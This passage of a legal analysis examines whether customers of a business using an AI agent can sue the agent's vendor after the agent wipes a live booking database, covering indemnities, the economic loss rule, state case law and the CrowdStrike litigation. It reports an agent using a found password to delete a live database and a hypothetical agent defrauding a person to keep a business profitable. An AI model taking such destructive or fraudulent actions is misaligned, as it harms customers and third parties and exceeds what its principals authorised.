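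The claim also covers only the deployer's own losses, which are whatever it spent on the emergency and up to $600,000 in liability to its customers. It doesn't cover the $3 million in bookings that the customers lost. A vendor could argue that the $600,000 is itself a consequential loss, which all three published contracts exclude.

The contract may forbid the transfer. Anysphere requires consent, which it may not unreasonably withhold. Anthropic requires consent without that condition and treats a transfer made without consent as void. OpenAI lets a customer assign the agreement only to a company that takes over substantially all its assets or business. Under the Restatement, a ban on assignment does not stop a party from assigning a right to damages for breach of the whole contract, unless the contract shows a different intention. A clause like Anthropic's, which covers "rights" and voids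 any forbidden transfer, gives the vendor a good argument that the parties intended something stricter. Courts have treated these clauses differently.

The deployer could avoid the question by keeping the claim, suing in its own name and promising the proceeds to its customers. Building contractors do this for their subcontractors. In Interstate Contracting v. City of Dallas (2004), the Texas Supreme Court accepted such "pass-through" claims, as long as the contractor remains liable to the subcontractor for the loss. If a court extended this rule to software, the deployer could pass through only what it owed its customers, $600,000 at most, and the vendor's cap would reduce that to $60,000.

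### Indemnities that send the bill back

A rental business could instead sue the vendor in negligence, where the vendor's liability cap doesn't automatically apply. But the vendor's contract may require the deployer to cover the cost of that lawsuit.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is the broadest of the three. The deployer must cover outsiders' claims related to its applications or to "Customer Content", defined to include both the customer's input and the model's output. A command to delete a database is arguably output. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities, so if 200 rental businesses won $3 million from a vendor with these terms, the vendor could try to recover all of it from the deployer. If it succeeded, the deployer would pay $15,000 for each rental business, despite the $3,000 limit in its own contracts with them.

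The vendors promise much less in return. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, extend its indemnity to output that infringes someone's intellectual property. None of the published contracts requires the vendor to cover a claim from a customer whose bookings the agent deleted.

State law limits a vendor's ability to pass on the cost of its own negligence. In Texas, under Ethyl v. Daniel Construction (1987), an indemnity covers the protected party's own negligence only if the contract specifically includes it. Anysphere's indemnity does not mention Anysphere's negligence, so it would probably fail in a case based on that negligence. California courts are also reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected party's active negligence. Under Anthropic's terms, neither side has to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the other's violation of law or breach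 of the agreement.

An enforceable indemnity would give the vendor a claim against the deployer, which may have no money left to pay. The vendor would still owe the same amount to a rental business that wins in court.

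## Suing the vendor in negligence: the economic loss rule

Each rental business in the booking example could sue the vendor in negligence for its full $15,000, since the vendor's cap doesn't automatically apply to such claims. But it would have to show that the vendor owed it a duty of care, and American courts rarely recognise such a duty to a stranger who has lost only money.

Courts once treated physical injury in much the same way. In the nineteenth century, someone hurt by a carelessly made product could generally sue only the seller, because they had no contract, or "privity", with the manufacturer. New York's highest court changed this in MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co. (1916). Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel's wooden spokes crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company but could have found the defect by inspecting it. Judge Benjamin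 Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it expects to use its product, if careless manufacture would endanger life and limb. Other states followed. Lack of privity is no longer a defence to a personal injury claim, as Whitten Law Office's *Recovery of Economic Loss from a Design Professional by a Contractor* (2015) notes.

Cardozo's reasoning rested on physical danger, so it did not help people who had only lost money. He refused to extend it to them in Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a case about a careless audit. But judges of the time did not yet sort claims by type of loss. According to Circo (2007), in *Placing the Commercial and Economic Loss Problem in the Construction Industry Context*, the leading decisions depended on privity, duty or whether the loss was too remote from the careless act. One of his examples is a 1903 case in which a printing company lost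 production time because a neighbour's builder had damaged the conduit for electric lines. The phrase "economic loss rule" appeared in fewer than 30 American cases before 1985 and in more than 5,000 over the next three decades.

### Four lines of cases

That count comes from Farnsworth's *The Economic Loss Rule* (2015), which traces the modern rule to four lines of cases that courts later tried to sum up in one sentence. Farnsworth led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Economic Harm, the American Law Institute's 2020 summary of this area of law.

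The best-known line of cases concerns products that perform badly. In Seely v. White Motor Co. (1965), the owner of a hauling business lost profits because a truck he had bought bounced violently. The California Supreme Court reasoned that tort law deals with the injuries a defective product causes, while warranty law deals with a product that merely performs badly. In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), the US Supreme Court took the same approach to ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves. Every state now accepts this principle. In Farnsworth's example, an exploding toaster can lead to a tort claim, but one that won't toast leads only to a contract claim.

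Courts also reject negligence claims in most disputes between parties to a contract. A mover who drops a box on a customer's foot has committed a tort and breached the contract. But if a builder carelessly finishes a house three months late, the owner can sue only for breach of contract.

The rental businesses are closer to people who lose money because someone carelessly performed a contract with somebody else. In *Plourde Sand & Gravel Co. v. JGI Eastern, Inc.* (2007), Plourde had supplied gravel for a road in New Hampshire. The town's engineers hired a testing firm, which reported that the gravel did not meet the town's specifications. Plourde had to remove and replace the gravel at its own expense, and according to its complaint, a later test showed that the original gravel had met the specifications. The New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of Plourde's claim against the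 testing firm. The two companies had no relationship, the engineers rather than Plourde had relied on the report, and the court could see no principled limit to liability if it let the claim proceed.

Finally, some people lose money because someone else's property is damaged. In Robins Dry Dock v. Flint (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the companies that had chartered the ship lost the use of it during repairs. The US Supreme Court held that they could not recover from the dry dock. New York's highest court reached a similar result in 532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center (2001). Part of an office tower's wall had fallen onto Madison Avenue, and the city closed 15 blocks for about two weeks. A delicatessen half a block away stayed shut for five weeks. The court held that the building's owner and managers owed a duty only to people who had suffered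 personal injury or property damage.

The booking example looks most like *Plourde*, because the vendor was carrying out its contract with the deployer when the agent wiped the records. If those records count as the deployer's property, the example also looks like *Robins*.

### The broad rule and the narrow one

Many courts generalised from these cases to a broad rule that nobody can recover pure economic loss in negligence. They then had to add exceptions for negligent misrepresentation, special relationships, professionals such as lawyers and accountants, fishermen whose waters are polluted, and heirs who lose a bequest because a lawyer made a mistake in the will. States recognise different exceptions. Farnsworth mainly objects that the broad rule creates a presumption against claims that no court had in mind when announcing it.

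The Restatement reserves the name "economic loss rule" for something much narrower, which is the ban on negligence claims between parties to the same contract. It deals with everyone else under separate headings. Four of its sections matter most here:

| Section | Rule | Effect in the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has a general duty to avoid carelessly causing economic loss. A claimant needs a recognised ground. | The rental businesses must find one. |
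| 3 | A party to a contract cannot sue the other party in tort for economic loss caused by negligence in negotiating or performing it. | The deployer cannot use negligence to escape the vendor's $60,000 cap. The section does not affect the rental businesses. |
| 6 | Someone who carelessly performs a service is liable to a limited group of people whom the service was meant to benefit and who relied on it. | The rental businesses may have a claim if the agent served them directly. |
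| 7 | Nobody can recover economic loss caused by unintentional injury to another person, or to property in which the claimant has no ownership interest. | The rental businesses lose if the records were the deployer's property. |

The narrow rule helps the rental businesses less than it first appears to. They would have to show that an exception applies under the broad rule, or that the vendor owed them a duty under the Restatement. Farnsworth insists that these differ, because a judge who follows the Restatement should approach an unfamiliar case with an open mind instead of presuming that the claim fails. That could matter in a case about AI agents, which would be unfamiliar. But *Plourde*, which the New Hampshire court decided under a broad rule, would have the same result under the narrow one, and Farnsworth uses its facts as a standard example of no liability.

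#### Negligent performance of services

Section 6 is the most promising ground in the table. Its central idea is invited reliance, which means the provider must apparently have acted to give the claimant something to rely on. Reliance that the provider could have foreseen is not enough. The usual example is an architect who draws plans for a building's owner, knowing that builders will use them to prepare bids. If the plans are full of errors and the winning builder loses money, section 6 lets the builder sue the architect, even though they have no contract.

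By contrast, two subcontractors on the same site cannot normally sue each other. An electrician may lose a week's work because a plumber finishes late, but the plumber was working for the main contractor and did not invite the electrician to rely on anything.

As with warranties, much depends on whether the rental businesses use the agent themselves. Suppose the agent works inside the booking software, takes instructions from rental businesses and confirms that it has saved their reservations. A business that stopped keeping its own copies because of those confirmations has relied on the agent, as the vendor must have expected. If the agent is a coding tool for the deployer's engineers, the rental businesses may not know it exists. In that case they can't have relied on it, and their position resembles the electrician's.

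### Testing the two reasons on an agent failure

Farnsworth gives two main reasons for limiting these claims. Courts prefer to leave financial risks to contracts, and they worry about liability that has no clear limit. (Economists add that one firm's loss is often another's gain, but courts have not relied on this.)

#### Deference to contract

Pure economic loss usually arises from a transaction, so the person at risk can think about it beforehand. A business can negotiate terms, pay more for a better guarantee or buy insurance. Insurance is a good substitute for a lawsuit here because money makes up for a lost profit much better than for a lost leg.

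The rental businesses had some of these options. Each could have looked for a supplier with a higher cap or bought insurance against a failure at a software supplier. Ordinary business interruption insurance would often not be enough, because it usually requires physical damage. The vendor also based its price on its own cap. It earns $60,000 a year from the deployer, and a $3 million negligence judgment would be 50 times that. If the chance of such a failure were one in a hundred each year, the vendor would have to charge $30,000 more a year just to cover the expected cost.

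William Powers, a Texas law professor, made a related argument about building sites that also fits software. If an architect is liable to every contractor, the architect charges the owner more, so the owner pays every contractor a little less. Contractors who would lose little from a delay then subsidise those who would lose a lot. If a vendor charged a deployer more for its agent to cover similar liability, the deployer would probably raise every customer's subscription by a similar amount. A rental business that prints its bookings each evening would then subsidise one that keeps no copies.

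The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the parties really bargained. A small rental business typically clicks through the deployer's terms and has never heard of the vendor. Farnsworth makes the same objection about small tradespeople who rely on an architect's drawings and don't realise that they need a contract to protect themselves. He also points out that a tort duty need not upset careful bargains, because a vendor that doesn't want the risk can require the deployer to indemnify it. The indemnity protects the vendor only if the deployer can pay, which is doubtful in the booking example.

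#### Fear of indeterminate liability

A careless driver endangers only the people nearby, but economic losses can spread from one contract to the next. If the deployer's 200 customers can sue, a travel agency that had to refund its clients' car hire and a hotel whose guests never arrived might also want to. These losses are all foreseeable, so foreseeability alone gives a court no obvious way to limit who can sue.

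In the booking example, I expect a claimant's lawyer would find this reason easier to answer than deference to contract. The deployer has a list of all 200 customers, and a court could limit the duty to the deployer's direct customers.

The vendor has a better argument if the court looks at its whole business. It may charge the same for an agent whether the deployer has 200 customers or 20,000, so it can't tell from its own sales how much it might owe. One faulty update could also reach many deployers on the same day. A vendor could partly solve this problem by asking deployers how many customers they have and charging accordingly, but it would still have to guess how much each customer might lose.

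Farnsworth adds that barring outsiders' claims is less troubling when somebody else is well placed to sue. The shipowner in *Robins* could sue the dry dock for the damage to the propeller, so the dry dock still had a reason to be careful. Here the deployer is in the shipowner's position, but the vendor's liability cap makes the deployer's claim a much weaker deterrent.

### Steps for a claimant without a vendor contract

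Under the Restatement's approach, a rental business would work through these steps:

1. **Check for a contract with the vendor.** A business that accepted the vendor's own terms in order to use the agent may have one. If the dispute falls within it, section 3 bars the negligence claim.
2. **Check for injury to its own person or property.** If there was any, ordinary negligence law applies to the resulting losses.
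3. **Check for damage to somebody else's property.** If the loss came from that, section 7 bars the claim.
4. **Look for invited reliance.** If the vendor meant the business to rely on its words or on the agent's work, and the business reasonably did so, it may have a claim under section 5 (misrepresentation) or section 6 (services).
5. **If nothing so far settles the matter, argue from the two reasons.** The business would argue that it had no realistic way to protect itself by contract and that the vendor's liability would have a clear limit.

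Steps 2 and 3 together can trap a claimant. A rental business may want to argue that data is property, so that the deletion counts as property damage. But if the deleted records belonged to the deployer, that argument brings the claim under section 7, which defeats it. The business therefore has to show that at least some of the records were its own.

For cases that reach step 5, Farnsworth gives examples with different outcomes. An heir who lost a bequest through a lawyer's mistake should probably be able to sue, since the client is dead and nobody else will. Someone who buys a house from its second owner should not be able to sue the original builder for defects.

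Farnsworth's hardest example is a worker who loses a job because a laboratory hired by the employer got a drug test wrong. In theory the worker could have negotiated protection from the employer, and the employer could sue the laboratory, but most workers can't get such terms, and an employer that can easily hire someone else has little reason to sue. Courts have ruled both ways in such cases, and Farnsworth thinks either result is defensible. A rental business with a $3,000 cap it could not negotiate is in a somewhat similar position, but its case is weaker than the worker's because it can compare suppliers and insure itself.

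### The booking example in four states

The vendor's contract may choose Texas or California law, but that choice does not bind a rental business that never signed the contract. To decide which state's law governs a tort claim, courts generally look at where the loss occurred, where the careless conduct happened and where the parties are based. If the 200 rental businesses are spread across the country, their claims could have different results.

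#### Texas

The main Texas authority is *LAN/STV v. Martin K. Eby Construction Company* (2014). LAN/STV drew the plans for a light rail line under a contract with the Dallas transit authority. Eby relied on those plans when it made the winning bid of just under $25 million. It expected to change about 10% of the drawings but had to change 80%, and it estimated its loss at nearly $14 million. Eby settled with the transit authority for $4.7 million and won a $2.25 million judgment against LAN/STV.

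The Texas Supreme Court overturned the judgment. It largely adopted the Restatement's reasoning but rejected its conclusion about architects, because Eby could have protected itself in its contract with the transit authority. The court thought a contractor relies mainly on the owner who presents the plans, and only secondarily on the architect. Its opinion lists nine jurisdictions that bar such claims and eight that allow them.

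A rental business relies on the deployer in much the same way, and its connection to the vendor is usually weaker than Eby's was to LAN/STV. The rental business could point out that Eby recovered about a third of its loss under its contract, while the rental business can recover at most a fifth. That probably would not help, because the court asked whether the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract, not how much the contract let them recover. The opinion also cites, without criticism, a 2000 appeals court decision holding that the developer of seismic survey software was not liable to an oil company that drilled a dry well.

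The general rule in Texas is settled, and it is fairly safe to predict that courts would apply it to an AI agent and that the rental businesses would lose.

#### New York

*532 Madison* is a serious obstacle in New York. Although the delicatessen's loss was plainly foreseeable, the court refused to distinguish it from every other business that lost customers. In *Hall v. United Parcel Service* (1990), the same court had refused to let an employee sue a company that carelessly gave a lie detector test for his employer.

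The best argument for the rental businesses comes from Landon v. Kroll Laboratory Specialists (2013). A man on probation alleged that a laboratory under contract to the county had wrongly reported a positive drug test, which extended his probation. New York's highest court let him sue the laboratory in negligence. It relied partly on an established exception for a contractor whose careless performance of its contract "launches a force or instrument of harm" against an outsider. An agent that deletes a live database fits that description fairly well.

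But Landon's main complaint was a loss of freedom, and the laboratory was testing him personally. A vendor would reply that its agent never dealt with any particular rental business, and that *532 Madison* governs a claim for lost sales. The rental businesses would probably lose. This is less certain than in Texas, because *532 Madison* concerned the duties of people who control buildings, and the state's highest court has not ruled on similar facts involving a failed software service.

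#### California

California once looked like the best state for this kind of claim. In J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory (1979), a restaurant rented space at an airport owned by Sonoma County. The county hired a contractor to renovate the heating and air conditioning, the contractor finished late, and the restaurant lost business. The California Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor in negligence, although the restaurant's only contract was with the county. A rental business is in a similar position toward its deployer's vendor.

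The court considered six factors. The table applies them to the booking example.

| *J'Aire* factor | Booking example |
|---|---|
| How far the transaction was intended to affect the claimant | Strong if the agent handles customers' bookings; weak if only the deployer's engineers use it |
| Foreseeability of the harm | Strong, especially after PocketOS |
| Certainty that the claimant suffered a loss | Strong if the business can reconstruct its bookings |
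| Closeness of the connection between the conduct and the loss | Fairly strong, though poor backups may also have contributed |
| Moral blame | Depends on what the vendor knew about earlier failures |
| Policy of preventing future harm | Favours the claimant, because the vendor otherwise pays only 2% of the loss |

Later decisions have made the first factor much more important, so a claimant can't simply count the factors. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), a months-long leak at a gas storage facility near Los Angeles led thousands of residents to move out temporarily, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to prevent purely economic loss. It explained that the restaurant in *J'Aire* had a special relationship with the contractor because the renovation was meant to benefit the restaurant, but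 the gas company had carried out no transaction for the benefit of the local businesses.

In Sheen v. Wells Fargo (2022), the court held that a borrower could not sue his lender in negligence over its handling of his requests to change his loan. The claim arose from the mortgage contract between them, so the *J'Aire* factors did not apply. That ruling does not directly weaken the rental businesses' claim against the vendor, because they have no contract with it.

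*Goonewardene*, the payroll case, is more worrying for the rental businesses. The court rejected the employee's contract claim and also refused to let her sue the payroll company in negligence, partly because wage laws already gave her strong remedies against her employer. The rental businesses could distinguish their case on that ground, because the deployer's cap leaves each of them $12,000 short.

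California law is settled that foreseeable economic loss is not enough. I expect the claim would probably fail for a coding tool, but would have a reasonable chance of surviving a motion to dismiss if the vendor designed the agent to serve the deployer's customers.

#### Florida

In *Tiara Condominium Association v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), a condominium association blamed its insurance broker for leaving it with too little cover when two hurricanes damaged the building. The Florida Supreme Court used the case to limit the economic loss rule to product liability. It had already held in *Indemnity Insurance Co. v. American Aviation* (2004) that the rule did not protect a company that serviced an aircraft's landing gear from a negligence claim by people who had no contract with it. The court in *Plourde* cited *American Aviation* and a Wisconsin case as the view of a few states.

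A vendor in Florida therefore has a reason to call its agent a product. It could cite *Garcia*, the chatbot case mentioned earlier, in which the federal judge treated Character Technologies' app as a product for some claims. The rental businesses would answer that the vendor's contract calls the agent a service. If the agent is a service, the economic loss rule does not apply.

The deployer's customers would still have to establish a duty of care. Their best precedent is *Curd v. Mosaic Fertilizer* (2010), in which the Florida Supreme Court let commercial fishermen sue a fertiliser company whose polluted water had spilled into Tampa Bay. The fishermen did not own the fish, but the court found that the spill threatened their livelihoods in a way that set them apart from the general public. The customers could argue that a deletion sets them apart in a similar way. The vendor would answer that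 *Curd* concerned pollution of a public resource, which courts often treat as a special case.

*Tiara*'s limit on the economic loss rule is settled, but it is still an open question whether a hosted agent is a product and whether its vendor owes a duty to a deployer's customers. Of these four states, Florida probably gives the rental businesses their best chance of winning against the vendor of a back-office agent, though they could easily lose on the question of duty.

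### Courts and AI systems

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether the economic loss rule bars a negligence claim by a deployer's customers against the vendor of an AI agent. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects the existing rules to block many such claims against model developers. In his example, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds an innocent person to do it. Even if the developer tested the model carelessly, the victim could not recover the lost money from the developer under ordinary negligence doctrine.

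Ramakrishnan compares this to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and repeats what sound like market tips. Someone who buys shares relying on them can't sue the trader. He finds it absurd that the law treats the two cases alike, and he proposes a new duty for agents that behave in ways that would be criminal or intentionally wrongful if a person did the same. That duty would cover a fraud more easily than an accidental deletion.

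Buyers of Tesla cars sued the company for exaggerating what its driver assistance software let the cars do, and Tesla argued early in the case that the economic loss rule barred their common-law claims. In May 2024, Judge Rita Lin let negligence and fraud-based claims proceed to the extent that buyers had relied on Tesla's statements about the cars' hardware and their ability to drive across the country (Carrier Management, 2024). The complaint still included negligence when the court certified classes of buyers in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025). These claimants had bought the product and complained about what Tesla told them, so the case offers little guidance for strangers who lost bookings.

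Nippon Life Insurance's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer, because Nippon is trying to recover money it lost through someone else's use of an AI system. Nippon (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped Graciela Dela Torre try to reopen a lawsuit she had already settled with the insurer. Nippon sued in federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026 to recover its legal costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026). Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that the complaint should be against the people who misuse ChatGPT.

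Nippon sued for interference with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law, not for negligence. Illinois law may explain the choice, because the state's Supreme Court has applied the economic loss rule even to claimants who have no contract with the defendant. The rule does not generally stop claims for intentional wrongs, and Nippon alleges that OpenAI intentionally induced Dela Torre to break the settlement. The rental businesses could not allege an intentional wrong, because nobody intended the agent to delete their bookings.

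## Losses outside the rule, and how earlier software suits ended

The economic loss rule applies to carelessness that costs someone only money. A rental business in the booking example could avoid the rule by showing that the agent damaged the business's own property, or that the vendor's conduct was worse than careless. Claimants have tried both arguments against software companies, most prominently after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike led to thousands of cancelled flights in July 2024.

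### Whether deleted records are property

If the deleted reservations belonged to the rental business and count as property, the income it lost on those bookings resembles the profit the bakery lost on its ruined dough. The business could then claim its full $15,000 in ordinary negligence, even if the records had no value to anyone else.

American courts have not settled whether data is property for this purpose, and several of the best-known rulings come from insurance disputes. In American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro (2000), a power cut wiped programming from the working memory of a computer distributor's three mainframes. A federal court in Arizona held that this was physical damage because the machines no longer worked, even though their circuits were intact. In America Online v. St. Paul Mercury (2003), customers complained that a new version of AOL's software had crashed their computers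 and lost their data. A federal appeals court held that data was not tangible property under AOL's insurance policy. It compared the problem to a forgotten combination, which makes a lock useless without damaging it.

Both courts were interpreting insurance policies, so neither ruling controls a negligence case. Since 2001, the standard American liability policy has excluded electronic data from its definition of property damage, so a vendor that lost on this argument might need a different kind of policy to cover the judgment.

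The most helpful precedent for the rental businesses is Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance (2007). Louis Thyroff sold insurance for Nationwide and leased its computer system, which copied his customer records and personal emails to Nationwide's central computers every day. When Nationwide ended the relationship, it took back the equipment and cut off his access to the records and emails. New York's highest court saw no reason to protect a paper document but not the same document on a computer. It held that a claim for conversion, which means wrongfully taking or destroying someone else's property, can cover electronic records.

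*Thyroff* concerned a deliberate taking. A court could accept it and still refuse to treat an accidental deletion as property damage, because nearly every software failure changes or destroys some data. If each of those changes were property damage, the economic loss rule would hardly ever protect a software company. A court could address this concern by distinguishing data that is gone from data that is temporarily unavailable. That distinction would help the claim in the booking example, because nobody restored the records in time. PocketOS is less clear, since a full copy of the data survived at Railway.

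#### Records that the deployer stores

The rental business must also show that it owned the records. If the deployer owned them, the claim fails because of the property argument explained above.

The rental business would naturally look to its contract with the deployer for evidence that it owns the data. Software contracts often state that the customer owns the data it enters. Such a clause mainly governs what the two parties may do with the data, but it is also good evidence of ownership against an outsider. The business could compare itself to someone who leaves a coat in a restaurant's cloakroom. If a careless electrician sets fire to the cloakroom, the coat's owner can sue the electrician for its loss, even though the restaurant had possession of the coat.

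The vendor would reply that a coat is a single object, whereas a booking record is an entry in a database that the deployer designed and runs. The deployer's billing history and software settings, which were also deleted, are plainly its own. A reservation is harder to classify because the rental business, the deployer and the driver may all have supplied part of it. *Thyroff* helps here because Nationwide held the only copies of the records, Thyroff could no longer reach them, and the court still accepted that they might be his. But the court did not have to decide who owned records that several parties had created.

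A sensible complaint would therefore describe the reservations the business itself entered and connect each lost rental to one of them. Bookings that never came in because the website was down remain pure economic loss, since no record of them ever existed.

### Product liability

Product liability is attractive to claimants because it can make a manufacturer strictly liable. In American law, the claimant must show that the defendant sold a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured a person or damaged the claimant's property other than the product itself.

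Courts disagree about whether software is a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary, defines products as tangible objects but lets courts include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two mushroom hunters fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product but suggested in passing that software might be one. In Rodgers v. Christie (2020), another federal appeals court held that a program for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia*, the chatbot case, the court treated some features of the app as a product. Courts increasingly tend to treat software as a product in cases about injured users, but those cases concern physical and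 psychological harm.

Claims about business software usually fail on the "other property" requirement. In Transport Corporation of America v. IBM (1994), a disk drive failed and a trucking company lost the use of its computer system for about 34 hours. A federal appeals court treated the drive as part of the system the company had bought. The product had therefore damaged only itself, and the company could not recover its lost income in tort.

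The booking example is better for the claimants on this point. In Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank because of a defective hydraulic system. The US Supreme Court held that a skiff and a net added by the boat's first owner were "other property" because they were not part of what the builder had sold. Booking records are even less connected to the agent. The deployer and its customers created them, often before the agent was installed, and the vendor supplied none of them. If a court accepts that data is property, it should treat these records as separate from the agent. Each rental business would still have to prove that the records were its own.

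Strict liability would also save the claimants less work than its name suggests. Many states require a person who claims a design was defective to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm. A rental business could argue that the agent should have been designed to ask a person before deleting live data. The vendor would answer that customers buy agents to avoid approving each step, and the court would weigh costs and risks much as it would in a negligence case.

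### Trespass and conversion

Conversion and trespass do not depend on carelessness, so the economic loss rule is a weaker defence to them. Trespass to chattels, which is interference with movable property less serious than conversion, still requires real harm. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court found no trespass because the messages had neither damaged the company's computers nor stopped them from working. Wiping a database would easily meet the harm requirement.

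Both torts require intent, but only the intent to do the act. Someone who destroys a neighbour's furniture, honestly believing it is rubbish, has committed conversion. In Kremen v. Cohen (2003), a fraudster used a forged letter to persuade Network Solutions to transfer a valuable web address to him. A federal appeals court let the real owner sue Network Solutions for conversion, even though the fraudster had deceived the company.

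With an AI agent, it is hard to find a person who intended the act. The vendor's employees intended to release the agent, but nobody at the company intended to delete this database. They may have known that among many thousands of customers some agent would eventually delete something, but that is usually not enough to show intent. Similarly, a developer who builds a skyscraper knows that workers will probably get hurt but doesn't intend their injuries.

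A court could instead look at what the agent did. At PocketOS, it sent a command whose only purpose was deletion. If a human contractor had found a password in an unrelated file and used it to wipe a live database, believing that it held test data, the mistake would not have been a defence to conversion. A court that treated the agent like an employee could reach the same result. But the agent was working for the deployer, so the court would most naturally attribute the deletion to the deployer, not the vendor. The rental business would then again have to sue the deployer, with its $3,000 cap.

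#### Computer trespass statutes

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue for damages. In International Airport Centers v. Citrin (2006), a departing employee permanently erased the files on a laptop his employer had lent him, and a federal appeals court allowed the employer to sue. An agent that wipes a database does much the same thing, but the act requires intentional damage or intentional access without permission. It also expressly excludes claims for negligent software design, and a vendor would rely on that exclusion.

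States have their own versions. Georgia's version includes data in its definition of property and lets victims recover lost profits, so it is useful to a business whose main loss is income. The defendant must have used the computer knowing it had no authority to do so. Delta Air Lines relied on this statute against CrowdStrike.

### Fraud and gross negligence

Most states allow a claim for intentional fraud even when the loss is purely economic. In Robinson Helicopter v. Dana (2004), a supplier changed how it made helicopter clutches but kept certifying that it had not. The California Supreme Court let the helicopter manufacturer recover its costs in tort. A rental business would have to show that the vendor knowingly made a false statement, that the vendor intended the business to rely on it, and that the business did, but in most cases the vendor has told the deployer's customers nothing.

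Gross negligence is extreme carelessness, such as ignoring an obvious and serious danger. Proving it could help the rental businesses in a state whose courts relax the economic loss rule for especially bad conduct, or support a claim for punitive damages if they already had a valid ground for suing. It does not by itself create a duty of care, and they don't need it to get past the vendor's liability cap, because they never agreed to the cap. A vendor that received several reports of its agent deleting live data and then released it unchanged to new customers would be a good target for a gross negligence claim.

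### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out an update to Falcon, its security software, that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta (2024) put its losses at more than $500 million in a complaint it filed in a Georgia state court that October.

According to the complaint, CrowdStrike's program was designed for 20 fields of data but the update supplied 21, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed. Delta alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. CrowdStrike had also released the update to everyone at once instead of starting with a small group, and had provided no way to reverse it. Delta had turned off automatic updates but received this one anyway.

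Delta sued CrowdStrike for breach of contract and added almost every claim described above, including computer trespass, trespass to personal property, fraud, gross negligence and strict product liability. It added these claims because the contract capped the company's liability and excluded consequential damages. CrowdStrike asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the economic loss rule "specifically precludes" such claims, NBC Philadelphia reported.

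On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta's allegations about CrowdStrike's testing were enough to support a gross negligence claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. She cited the CrowdStrike president's public admission that the company had done something "horribly wrong". She also let the computer trespass claim proceed, because an update sent against Delta's chosen settings could amount to knowing access without authority. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim.

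Reports disagree about whether any of the fraud claim survived. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that the whole claim was dismissed. A Reuters report in The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025), states that a narrower claim survived about CrowdStrike's promise not to put an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers. Reuters is probably right, because the passage CRN quotes rejects only the alleged misrepresentations made before the 30 June 2022 contract.

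The ruling is a limited victory for Delta. Ellerbe rejected Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, and Transportation Today quotes her reasoning that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have contracted out of it. Georgia judges may dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no valid claim exists, so the surviving claims passed a low test. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any award to less than $10 million, which is under 2% of what Delta says it lost and about the same share that the vendor pays in the booking example.

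The case has moved slowly since then. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, from early 2026, reports that CrowdStrike had countersued and that the court had not set a trial date. CrowdStrike stated in its report for the quarter to 30 April 2026 that the parties were still exchanging evidence. The company recorded $18.1 million in expenses for the incident and related matters that quarter, after insurance, which is more than its lawyer expects Delta to win.

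### The passengers' suit against CrowdStrike

Unlike Delta, the passengers who sued CrowdStrike had no contract with it, which makes their lawsuit the closest large-scale match for the booking example. Eight travellers who had flown on various airlines sued for negligence and public nuisance on behalf of everyone whose flights the outage had delayed or cancelled. They sought compensation for replacement flights, hotels, meals, taxis and missed work.

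A federal court in Texas dismissed *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike, Inc.* on 18 June 2025 without deciding whether CrowdStrike owed the passengers a duty or whether the economic loss rule applied. It relied on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stops states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". Courts read this to include negligence claims under state law. The passengers could not have sued the airlines over rebooking and missed connections, and the court held that they could not avoid the act by suing an airline's supplier.

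The passengers replied that CrowdStrike sells the same software to all sorts of businesses. The court pointed to their own complaint, which alleged that airlines relied heavily on such systems and that passengers relied on CrowdStrike to keep flights on schedule. These allegations were meant to support a duty of care by showing a closer relationship between the vendor and the people who lost money, but they also made it easy for the court to find that the claim related to airline services.

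The court added that a vendor facing such claims would probably charge airlines more. This resembles Powers's argument about architects and building contractors, but the court used it to interpret a federal statute. A judge in a case about car rental software could use the same reasoning to refuse to recognise a duty.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, affirmed the dismissal on 20 May 2026 in an unpublished decision that gives no reasons. The passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, as Chiem (2026) reported in *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*. No ruling on that request appears to be public.

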